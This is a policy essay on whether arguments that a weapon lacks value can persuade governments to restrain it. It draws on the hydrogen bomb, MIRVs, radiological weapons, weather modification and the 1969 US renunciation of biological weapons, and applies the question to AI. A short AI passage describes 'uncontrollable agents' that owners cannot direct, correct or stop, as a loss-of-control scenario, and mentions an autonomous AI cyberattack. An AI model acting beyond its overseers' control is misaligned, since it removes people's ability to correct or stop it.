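# Persuading governments that a dangerous AI capability is not worth having: the record with weapons and the prospects for AI

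## What it means to argue that a weapon is not worth having

A utility argument against a weapon is that a state should go without it because the state would gain little from having it. Admirals, scientists and diplomats have argued this about submarines, hydrogen bombs and germ weapons, and some people now argue it about artificial intelligence (AI). Such arguments are part of the history of arms control, which *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines as agreements among states to control how they research, build, field or use certain weapons. States usually compete in weapons without agreed limits, partly because the openness that would reassure a rival might also show the rival where to strike.

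Restraint is any deliberate limit on building, holding or using a capability, from a full ban to a rule on use, with or without a signed agreement. Renunciation is a narrower term for a state's declared decision to give a weapon up, alone or by treaty. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, ending the American programme after his adviser Henry Kissinger had received studies of what the National Security Archive describes as the weapons' "high risk and limited utility". Most of the world's states renounced anti-personnel landmines by joining the 1997 treaty against them.

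### Utility arguments and moral appeals

The American debate over the hydrogen bomb produced both a utility argument and a moral appeal in a single weekend. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. None of the eight members present on 29 and 30 October supported an all-out effort to build it.

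Six of them wrote that if the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb, reprisals with America's existing atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". This is a utility argument, because they assumed that the United States wanted to be able to hit back and disputed only that it needed a new weapon to do so. They also rejected deterrence in kind, which means keeping a weapon in order to threaten retaliation with the same type of weapon. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". This is a moral appeal, which doesn't depend on how useful the bomb would be.

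A general who feels no horror at a weapon may still accept that it wastes money, though he is likely to change his mind once somebody builds a better version. A moral appeal that spreads widely enough can create a weapons taboo, a shared belief that using a certain weapon is unacceptable however useful it is. States seem to weigh both usefulness and morality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth treat a state's desire for arms control as a balance between a weapon's military value and its "horribleness". They find that most successful bans cover weapons that were not particularly effective. Poison gas is a partial exception, because most states have given it up even though the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim.

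Advocates rarely keep the two kinds of reasoning apart. The six members who relied on the atomic stockpile also warned of a "weapon of genocide", and Fermi and Rabi also noted that the stockpile gave the United States adequate means of retaliation. Mixing the two is natural, but it lets opponents suspect that advocates shaped their calculations to fit their moral views.

### Military utility and strategic value

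A weapon can be useful militarily or strategically. Military utility is how much a weapon helps forces achieve their aims in battle, compared with their other means. In *Military utility*, Andersson, Bang and colleagues (2015) break it into effectiveness, affordability and how well the system fits the forces that would use it, and they treat it as dependent on the particular user and context. Strategic value is how much a capability improves a state's overall position, including deterrence, bargaining power and the reactions of rivals.

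A weapon can be very useful militarily and still leave its owner no better off. The clearest case is probably the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), a missile that carries several nuclear warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, and they did well by the measures of Andersson and colleagues. They could overwhelm Soviet missile defences, fitted onto missiles the country already had, and were a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the 1972 arms agreement known as SALT I capped the number of missiles on each side but did not limit MIRVs. The White House estimated at the time that America's 1,710 missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side.

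The lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Both sides then faced a new danger. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile in its silo, but a missile with several warheads can destroy several missiles and all the warheads they carry, so whoever fires first in a crisis gains a great deal. Kieninger calls the policy self-defeating. Kissinger, who had helped to make it, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about "a MIRVed world", as Michael Krepon, a veteran analyst of arms control, recounts in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). Kissinger had gone ahead with MIRVs as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year, which explains his choice but does less to justify the result.

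### Five forms of the argument

In November 1949 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sent President Harry Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, that contains every common form of the utility argument. Each form rests on different evidence and fails in a different way.

**The weapon does not work well.** Evidence for this form of the argument comes from realistic trials and from use in war, and a convincing success by anybody refutes it. The commissioners gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working. The General Advisory Committee admitted that only building and firing the bomb could settle whether it worked. A government that wants proof about a weapon that does not yet exist therefore has to do what the argument advises against. Doubt about the hydrogen bomb lasted about two years. After the physicist Edward Teller's work in 1951 made it clear that the bomb was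 possible, Oppenheimer reversed his position, largely because he now thought a Soviet bomb inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

**Nobody can control it.** A weapon may work perfectly and still harm its owner's own troops or people. The commissioners thought that the radioactivity from perhaps ten of the new bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, and they were waiting for a better estimate. This form of the argument needs evidence about how effects spread after release and whether they reach the owner. An owner could answer it with a safer design or with protection that nobody else has. The committee already suspected that designers could make the contamination worse or, possibly, milder. An owner who does not mind the spillover can ignore the argument.

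**It adds nothing to the weapons the state already holds.** This argument compares the new weapon with what the same money and effort would buy in existing weapons. The commissioners reported that a programme of Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs. The argument fails if there is even one job that only the new weapon can do, and Gordon Dean, a commissioner who disagreed with the majority, suggested several. He wrote that the knowledge that one American bomb could obliterate Moscow might deter an attack, and that the weapon could be used against a fleet or a large concentration of troops. The argument also depends heavily on which weapons a state already holds, and America's atomic stockpile would give a state without one no reason to forgo the Super.

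**It would help weaker rivals more than its owner.** The commissioners worried that an enemy could bring a very large bomb in by ship, which might leave the United States more exposed than Russia. The classic case is an older British one, which Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle retells in his introduction to Fyfe's *Submarine Warfare, Past, Present, and Future* (1902). When the inventor Robert Fulton showed his underwater weapons to Prime Minister William Pitt, Lord St Vincent, the head of the navy, called Pitt a fool for encouraging a way of fighting that Britain, as ruler of the seas, did not need and that might end its rule. Nearly a century later, his successor George Goschen made a similar argument in Parliament, describing the submarine as essentially a weapon for naval powers on the defensive and saying that Britain should look for a way to counter it other than building its own (Hansard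 1900).

The evidence for this form of the argument comes from geography, wealth and the current balance of forces, and Goschen probably judged those correctly. The weak point was his assumption that Britain's choice would affect other countries' choices. The Spectator (1900) called his reasoning "surely absurd" within weeks, because submarines were no more defensive than torpedo boats, which Britain did build. French submarines went on improving. By 1902 a British yard was building submarines to an American design, and Fremantle wrote that the navy had been "forced to follow suit".

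**It would provoke a reaction that leaves its owner worse off.** The commissioners expected that rival programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way". Their chairman, David Lilienthal, added that much of the world would conclude that America had given up on peace. This form of the argument is the hardest to prove in advance because it depends on forecasting other people's decisions. The standard rebuttal is that the rival will go ahead anyway, and Dean argued on those grounds that renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Even a sound forecast may not persuade a government. In 1969 the American arms control agency predicted that the largest Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978, and in July 1970 Kissinger warned Nixon in writing of the danger to America's own missiles, but the United States still went ahead with deploying its own multiple-warhead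 missiles.

Political reactions to a weapon, as well as military ones, can make it not worth having. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, concludes that President Jimmy Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon with less blast and more radiation, because he believed the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) kept the option open and tied his final decision to Soviet restraint.

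These differences affect how far a state has to trust its rivals. If a weapon achieves nothing, a rival who builds it in secret gains nothing, and a state can give it up without checking on anyone. If the worry is an arms race, a state benefits from holding back only if its rival does too, so it needs verification, a way to check that the rival is keeping its promise.

In January 1950, Truman rejected the committee's advice and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. In 1975, after the committee's report had become public, the physicist Herbert York reexamined the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American. The magazine judged that the committee's opposition now appeared "basically correct".

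### Who has to accept it

The argument's chances depend heavily on its audience. An adviser speaking to his own government shares its aims and can often see its secrets, so his estimate of a weapon's worth has some credibility from the start. His opponents are the people who want the weapon. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the Super, and that a congressional subcommittee had returned from the laboratories full of enthusiasm. Once a weapon is in service, there are also officers and officials whose work depends on it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest in the CNAS study that this makes weapons easier to ban before they enter service, although the worth of an untried weapon is also harder to judge.

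A rival government that hears the same argument asks what the speaker stands to gain. When Soviet diplomats raised the idea of banning MIRVs, Kissinger teased their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for being "very smart indeed" to propose a ban on something America had and the Soviet Union lacked. In 1949 the committee's majority had hoped that the United States could set limits on war by its own example, but Dean answered that the example would have "no good effect on the Kremlin". A government also can't easily choose who hears its argument. Goschen told the House of Commons that nations expecting to be on the defensive would naturally develop submarines, and any French officer who read the speech could have taken it as encouragement.

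Non-state groups, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, are even harder to persuade. They have no arsenal that would make a new weapon redundant, and the claim that a weapon favours the weak over the strong gives them a reason to want it. Fear of reprisal is a major reason armies hold back. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Hitler, who at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to answer in kind. A group without cities has less to fear. It might still be put off by a weapon that fails or kills its own members, but a government cannot count on the reasons that persuaded its own generals to persuade such a group.

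### Three AI capabilities

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than the submarine, and Lamberth and Scharre liken a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". A utility argument about AI therefore has to be about a particular use. Three uses come up repeatedly in the debate.

Autonomous cyber-offence means AI systems that attack computer networks with little or no human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes systems that find software flaws and write malicious code, and says that both criminals and state-linked attackers use AI. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's threat analysts described what they called the first fully automated AI attack, which they attributed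 to Russian-speaking hackers. The target was in France, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

Biological uplift is the added ability to cause harm with biology that a person or state gains from using AI. Much relevant knowledge is already in libraries or known to specialists, so researchers use uplift studies to try to measure what AI adds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these studies as tests of how much a model actually increases a would-be attacker's capabilities.

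An uncontrollable agent is an AI system that acts on its own and that its owner cannot reliably direct, correct or stop. Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as producing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The concern is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Presumably no government would want an agent it could not control; it would be trying to build a powerful one that obeyed.

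People now openly debate whether governments should hold back on AI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin traces the alarm to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers, and adds that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Could a utility argument persuade governments to restrain any of these three capabilities where warnings of danger may not, and would the restraint last? The British navy persuaded itself not to build submarines, but was building them within two years. A weapon's value changes as the technology improves and rivals act, so a government that gives one up as useless has reason to reconsider whenever it starts to seem more useful.

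## Radiological weapons and weather modification, 1941–1979

Several governments have worked on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. All of them stopped without a treaty and with little outside pressure. The idea entered American planning in May 1941, when the Uranium Committee, a group of scientists advising the government, listed three possible military uses of atomic fission. The first was scattering radioactive material over enemy territory from aircraft, followed by engines for ships and "violently explosive bombs". Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, who had published a history of the American and Soviet programmes in 2020, recount this in an interview with Kaplan, in *Death Dust*. In the same month as the committee's report, a science-fiction magazine published a Robert Heinlein story about a very similar weapon.

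### Why the programmes ended

Some Soviet scientists also proposed radiological weapons in 1941, without success. Bidgood explains in International Security's podcast *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021) that serious Soviet work began only in the late 1940s, after intelligence reports of American interest. The American programme lasted until about 1954 and the Soviet one until about 1958. Both countries tested weapons, but neither deployed any.

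Radiological weapons were hard to produce and maintain, although they had looked like an easier alternative to nuclear bombs. In the United States, they also competed with plutonium production for reactors, and plutonium had priority because most nuclear bombs needed it. American and Soviet test devices spread their contents poorly, and the Soviet trials harmed the people who ran them.

Some drawbacks of radiological weapons would have remained even with better engineering. Jerzy Zaleski, a former UN disarmament official, gives the usual military objections in *New Types and Systems of WMD* (2011). Contamination slows the attacker's own advance and leaves captured ground uninhabitable, and radiation disables soldiers so slowly that the enemy has time to retaliate massively.

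Both governments had alternatives to radiological weapons. In *Death Dust* (2023), Potter, Bidgood and colleagues find that the American advocates persuaded enough military and technical officials to get a testing programme, but never found a compelling mission for the weapon. They lost out on funding to better-established chemical weapons and the fast-growing nuclear arsenal. Bidgood sees the same pattern in the Soviet Union, where interest faded once the country had powerful nuclear weapons.

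Luck and personalities mattered too. American intelligence missed the Soviet programme entirely, so the weapon's American supporters could not argue that the United States had to match it. Soviet intelligence on the American programme was good, and Soviet work stopped after American work did. By 1958 the senior Soviet officials who had backed the weapon were also no longer in office. Bidgood, Meyer and Potter write in *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons* that the outcome was "by no means preordained". If Washington had known of the Soviet programme, it might well have kept a weak weapon for some years to deter the Soviet Union from using its own.

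Moral objections seem to have played a small part. Some Americans called the weapons insidious and compared them to poison gas, while supporters answered that an army could warn civilians to leave before contaminating an area. Bidgood finds this debate much more limited than the one over nuclear weapons, probably because nobody got as far as planning how to use radiological ones. Britain may be a partial exception. A reviewer for the Lowy Institute attributes its decision to both moral and practical doubts, although Potter and colleagues emphasize that the weapons' own advocates came to admit that chemical weapons were better. British interest had all but ended by 1952, the year Britain first tested a nuclear weapon.

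Egypt and Iraq are useful cases because neither had a nuclear arsenal that would have made radiological weapons redundant. The evidence about Egypt is mostly circumstantial. Its small programme of the early 1960s relied on foreign experts, and Egypt dropped it for reasons unrelated to any progress towards a nuclear bomb. Iraq tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s and then gave up because of technical and political obstacles. Iraq's chemical weapons make its case weaker evidence, but the two cases suggest that radiological weapons had problems whether or not a state had a better weapon.

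Potter and colleagues caution against inferring much about terrorists from any of this. An army that wants to deny ground to an enemy needs far more from such a weapon than a group that wants to cause panic. In 1995 Chechen militants left a small amount of radioactive material in a Moscow park without dispersing it, and Zaleski counts this as psychological warfare.

### The draft treaty of 1979

Diplomats thought radiological weapons unimportant well before they tried to ban them. In 1970 the disarmament conference in Geneva considered a Dutch paper on the subject and agreed that radiological warfare did not seem to be "of much practical or arms control significance". The United States came to support a treaty in 1976 because nuclear power was spreading radioactive material to many more countries. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all new weapons of mass destruction, but Western governments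 refused to ban weapons that nobody could yet define. Radiological weapons were one of the few specific cases on which the two sides could make progress.

On 10 July 1979 the two governments presented a joint proposal to the Committee on Disarmament (*Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting*, 1979). States would promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, possess or use radiological weapons. The proposal exempted nuclear explosives. Verification would be light. Governments would consult one another, a committee of experts could look into doubts, and complaints could go to the UN Security Council. The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, said that his government was satisfied with these provisions, which would make sense if cheating would have gained a government little.

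Both delegates spoke of radiological weapons as a future possibility. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, talked about preventing the weapon's "emergence", although his country had tested prototypes more than twenty years earlier. Bidgood and colleagues think secrecy about the earlier programmes hurt the treaty, because several delegations did not know about them and gave the subject low priority.

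No government defended the weapon in the talks that followed, but the talks still produced no treaty. Sweden wanted the treaty to cover attacks on civilian nuclear installations too, since bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material. The idea gained support after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, but other governments objected that it would prolong the negotiations. Some delegations wanted the treaty to include provisions for nuclear disarmament. The negotiators separated the subjects of radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear installations in 1982, recombined them in 1984 and separated them again in 1987. By 1992 they had an advanced draft but still no agreement on its scope or definitions, and the committee has not met since. Germany proposed reopening the matter in 2002 because of concerns about terrorism, but nobody followed up on the proposal.

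The weapon's low value probably made the treaty harder to finish. Governments have no strong reason to block a ban on a useless weapon, but they also have little reason to make concessions to get one. The superpowers were offering to forgo something they had already abandoned. Other states cared more about their own reactors and the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, and they could use the talks to raise both issues.

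Opinions differ on whether the missing treaty matters. Zaleski doubts that the conference should keep the subject on its agenda at all. Bidgood and colleagues want to revive the ban, and point to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone that President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. Its warhead is reportedly designed to increase radioactive contamination. Poseidon is an awkward example because its warhead is a nuclear explosive, which the 1979 draft would not have covered. But it shows that military planners can regain interest in contamination after decades of neglect. Without a treaty, the main barrier is each government's current opinion of the weapon.

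### Weather as a weapon

Weather modification did produce a treaty, even though the United States had used it in war. From 1966 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to extend the rainy season, in the hope of softening roads and washing out river crossings that North Vietnamese forces used. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff called the results "limited and unquantifiable" in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a secret paper of August 1974.

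A committee of senior officials first considered the question in 1972, without access to all the classified data. Herman Pollack, a State Department official, told Kissinger in *Fulbright Letter—Pell Resolution* what would decide the matter for its members. If there was convincing evidence that weather modification was essential to national security, they thought the United States should keep the option. If it was "possibly useful under limited circumstances but not essential", most would support early consideration of a ban. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted the weapon. The Defense Department disagreed, and Nixon deferred the decision.

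Pressure from outside the administration came mainly from Senator Claiborne Pell, whose resolution calling for a treaty passed the Senate by 82 votes to 10 in July 1973. His main argument was that the techniques were dangerous. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974), he warned that unrestricted military use could lead to "vastly more dangerous techniques" and irreparable harm to the global environment. He blamed the delay on the armed services, which he said wanted to keep their options open.

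Pollack had opposed an earlier version of the resolution in 1972, arguing that the technology and the means of checking a ban were too uncertain. By late 1973 he was telling Kissinger that this position was no longer credible. Officials had concluded that the military value of weather modification was "severely limited by fundamental physical constraints". On 25 January 1974, the day of Pell's hearing, Kissinger ordered a Pentagon study. His memorandum, *Military Aspects of Weather and Other Modification Activities*, asked how useful the techniques were and whether other means could achieve the same objectives.

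The Pentagon had mixed views on the military value of modifying the environment. According to the Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*, even the most advanced techniques, for fog and rain, were minimally developed. The armed forces had only two programmes in operation, both for clearing fog. The Pentagon saw limited military use in changing the climate or the oceans, and radar bombing and all-weather weapons already let forces fight in bad weather. But it also thought that disturbing the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, might significantly disrupt radio and missile tracking, and it insisted on further research to avoid a technological surprise.

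Guhin's summary was more sceptical. He called weather modification a "weapon of opportunity", because a commander would need suitable clouds at the same time and place as a tactical opening, and could not arrange both. Attempts to change the climate might damage the user's own, and nobody could control an artificial earthquake. He left the ionosphere out of the options for restraint and suggested further study.

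These judgments seem to have softened the military's opposition to an agreement without ending it. The office of the Secretary of Defense now recommended banning techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still preferred no restraints, but accepted that this ban would not seriously damage the country's military position. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban all hostile uses.

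The narrower ban required the armed forces to give up very little. Guhin noted that critics could accuse the United States of offering to give up only techniques it did not have, while keeping the one it had used in Southeast Asia. He thought the military case for keeping rainmaking was weak, but he recommended starting with the narrower ban because a few aircraft seeding clouds might escape detection. At a meeting in August 1974, Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department said that the country lacked the technology for most of what the narrower ban would cover, according to the National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*. Kissinger called the practical differences between the two proposals "really quite negligible", since both allowed research to continue. President Gerald Ford chose the narrower approach that October, in *National Security Decision Memorandum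 277*, which Kissinger issued.

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already agreed at their July 1974 summit to discuss the subject. Their governments presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977 and entered into force in October 1978. Its central rule forbids hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" against another member state (*ENMOD Fact Sheet*, 2016). This wording is close to the Pentagon's preferred option and probably does not cover brief, local rainmaking. The convention has 78 member states, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. Zaleski lists it among the treaties on "rather exotic weapons" that governments had practically forgotten after a few review conferences.

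Officials doubted the military value of both weapons, so those doubts cannot explain why the ban on weather modification succeeded and the radiological ban failed. One obvious difference is that 82 senators had asked for the weather treaty. The doubts mattered because they left the Pentagon with few arguments against the treaty.

### Finding out and being persuaded

The United States and the Soviet Union each lost faith in radiological weapons through their own trials and comparisons. Officials who get disappointing results from their own tests don't have to wonder whether somebody is misleading them. Such findings are expensive, though, and other countries learn little from them if they stay secret. The United States carried out its major declassification of radiological records only in the 1990s, too late for the Iraqi officials who ordered their own tests in the 1980s. The Soviet Union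 did apparently respond to the American loss of interest, but it was watching what the Americans did and didn't need to trust their statements.

Explaining to a rival why a weapon is useless can also backfire. When American officials prepared for the weather talks in September 1974, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to discussing possible military uses in detail. Its officials warned in the National Security Council's *Illustrative Scenarios for Bilateral U.S.-Soviet Talks on Environmental Warfare* that such a discussion "could stimulate military interest where there is none today". The Joint Chiefs did not want to give up options that a technological breakthrough might make valuable.

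Soviet interest in a ban had made American officials suspicious. At the August meeting William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, complained that he could not understand why Moscow wanted one. Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union might have discovered something and wanted to stop the United States from following, but he thought it more likely that Soviet leaders had wanted something to sign at the summit, or were worried about American research and hoped to learn more about it.

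## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

In 1969 the United States had a small stock of biological weapons and a plant in Arkansas that could start production within 30 days. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, President Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had produced results. His decision is a harder test of the utility argument than the cases of radiological weapons and weather modification, which had disappointed most people who tried them. He also made it without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His officials kept detailed minutes, so we can see how much doubts about the weapons' usefulness mattered.

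### Pressure for a review

Public anger in the late 1960s was mostly about chemicals rather than germs. Thousands of scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson in 1967, largely over the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam (Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). In 1968 thousands of sheep died after a nerve-gas test at the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Congressional hearings in the spring of 1969 examined the dangers of storing, moving and testing chemical weapons. That summer the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut the entire $16 million authorization for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons.

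In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Most members of the United Nations thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits using either kind of weapon in war, already covered what the United States was doing in Vietnam. The United States had signed the protocol, but the Senate had never approved it.

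On 30 April Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, urged Kissinger to start a review immediately because he expected criticism to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that Kissinger and his staff agreed, and the review formally began on 28 May. It was to examine the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons and the plans for using them. The staff of the National Security Council found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on either chemical or biological weapons. Presidents had paid little attention to the biological programme, and Kissinger thought this had restrained it, since high-level interest sometimes raises a programme's priority.

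### Two views from the Pentagon

The Defense Department's civilian and military leaders disagreed about whether to keep its biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the full range, including lethal weapons and "incapacitants", which are meant to make people too ill to fight. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to keep only defensive research.

Laird managed his department's part in the review closely. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists the papers that passed between officials. At a staff meeting that summer, Laird objected to the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together a chemical warfare programme and what he called biological research. He told Warren Nutter, an assistant secretary, to include the views of every interested part of the department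 and to consult him as officials drafted papers on the main issues. "I requested this study and I'm most interested in it," he added by hand. The department's contribution was late, so Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. The department's summary report, produced three days later, had "Biological Research Programs" in its title, although the country still had a stock of biological weapons.

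The Army ran the biological laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. Nobody from either place is on the lists of participants for the two decisive meetings, in October and November. The Joint Chiefs' representatives defended biological weapons at those meetings, and they also had chemical weapons to defend.

In the summer of 1969, the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, finished a study recommending that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the study in a letter to Kissinger on 22 October. He also wanted any decision to end the programme to be widely publicised, because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical.

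The scientists objected mainly that biological weapons act slowly. An army under attack needs weapons that take effect before the battle is over, but people who catch a disease do not fall ill at once. The effects were also hard to predict, because they depended on how the disease spread and how people responded to it. An epidemic might reach people the attacker did not want to harm and last long after the fighting. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a major attack.

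### The October meeting

Kissinger tested these objections on 30 October 1969, when he chaired a meeting of officials from the main departments in the White House Situation Room. According to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), he summarized the case against lethal biological weapons by saying that retaliating with them would be slow, because it would take time to detect an attack, more time to deliver a counter-attack, and still more for the counter-attack to work. Vincent McRae of the Office of Science and Technology said that military commanders would probably choose such weapons only in rare circumstances.

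Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, had to identify a purpose that only biological weapons could serve. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine the United States using them first in some circumstances, almost as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would then be using nuclear weapons as well. Kissinger asked why it would need both. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction was desired, and mentioned Western Europe. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy said the population could be prepared.

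Vannoy's better argument was that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. The claim that nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant depended on keeping plenty of nuclear weapons, and talks with Moscow about limiting them were about to begin. Kissinger asked whether the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would make this point to the National Security Council, and Vannoy said that the Joint Chiefs' staff would recommend it. The minutes of the council's November meeting do not record the chairman doing so.

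He also argued for incapacitants, which might help American troops capture an island without destroying it. Kissinger asked whether these agents would kill people who were already weak. Vannoy acknowledged that they would cause some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick. McRae added that officials had little data for judging how well the weapons would work, even on an island. By November Kissinger was telling the president's advisers that the American incapacitant was "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

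Edward Proctor of the CIA said that the agency had no information about Soviet plans, and Vannoy said that without inspections the United States could not tell whether another country was producing biological weapons. This ignorance might have been a strong reason to keep the American weapons, and it would have been a serious problem if Nixon had been offering to trade them for Soviet ones. It mattered less if he meant to give them up anyway. William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would be "less acute" if the United States limited itself to research, and his colleague Richard Pedersen added that it could then support a treaty for whatever it might gain. Such a treaty followed in 1972, although the verification problem was still unsolved.

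Kissinger sent the officials' paper back for rewriting. It had divided the subject into eleven issues, and he wanted three groups: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol, which raised awkward questions about tear gas and herbicides. The change made the paper easier to read. It also gave Laird much of what he wanted, because Nixon could now give up one type of weapon without weakening the case for the other.

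The officials finished their revised report on 10 November. Kissinger then wrote a much shorter paper for Nixon, dated 17 November, and told him he needed to read only that and his talking points. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the paper with the minutes of the meeting that followed. Nixon could keep both lethal weapons and incapacitants, keep incapacitants only, limit the programme to research for attack and defence, or limit it to research for defence and protection against technological surprise. Kissinger recommended the last option and reported that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

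Kissinger's paper also included the Joint Chiefs' argument that lethal biological weapons might help to deter a biological attack and would give the president another option, and that a stock would take a long time to rebuild. The officials' longer report added that keeping the option open would cost very little. The other agencies answered that nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic attack and that nobody could be sure of controlling biological weapons. They also argued that incapacitants were useful mainly for first use, which most countries would consider illegal.

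### General Wheeler gives way

The National Security Council met on 18 November for less than two hours. Nixon began by calling the topic "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge".

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the biological programme's major value was deterrence, and that if deterrence failed, the country would have a modest ability to retaliate in kind. Without the programme, a president facing a biological attack would have to respond with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which might start a nuclear war. The programme was also cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. If the government closed the Pine Bluff plant, getting it working again would take two to three years.

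Wheeler's case had obvious weaknesses. He admitted that the stockpile amounted to pounds rather than tons, and that he did not know what the Soviet Union had. DuBridge then questioned whether the weapons would be useful for retaliation. The disease might take two weeks to appear, he said, and retaliation might take two weeks more. Nobody knew how the disease would spread. DuBridge thought chemical weapons would be a better alternative to a nuclear response. If he was right, the United States did not need biological weapons to fill the gap Wheeler had described.

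After a short exchange about the British draft treaty, Wheeler gave way and said he would accept a minimal biological programme aimed at defence. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said. The minutes do not record anyone pressing him. He had spent most of his opening statement on chemical weapons, and he may have decided to save his influence for them.

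Laird, the defence secretary, had the same priority. He told the meeting that biological weapons did not have "a deterrent quality" and that the government was falling into a trap by treating them together with chemical weapons, because people who opposed biological warfare ended up opposing chemical warfare too. He had told Kissinger on the telephone the night before that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". So he had reason to give up biological weapons both because he thought they had little value and because he thought they were endangering chemical weapons, which he valued.

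Much of the remaining discussion was about presentation. Laird complained that the officials' paper had no plan for handling Congress and the press, and Nixon agreed that it was not a good paper. He asked for a simple statement within 48 hours, to come out on a Sunday in time for the Monday newspapers. William Rogers, the secretary of state, saw little disagreement left to settle.

### What Nixon announced

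On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce every form of biological warfare, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. It would also support the principles of the British draft treaty. Nixon explained in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

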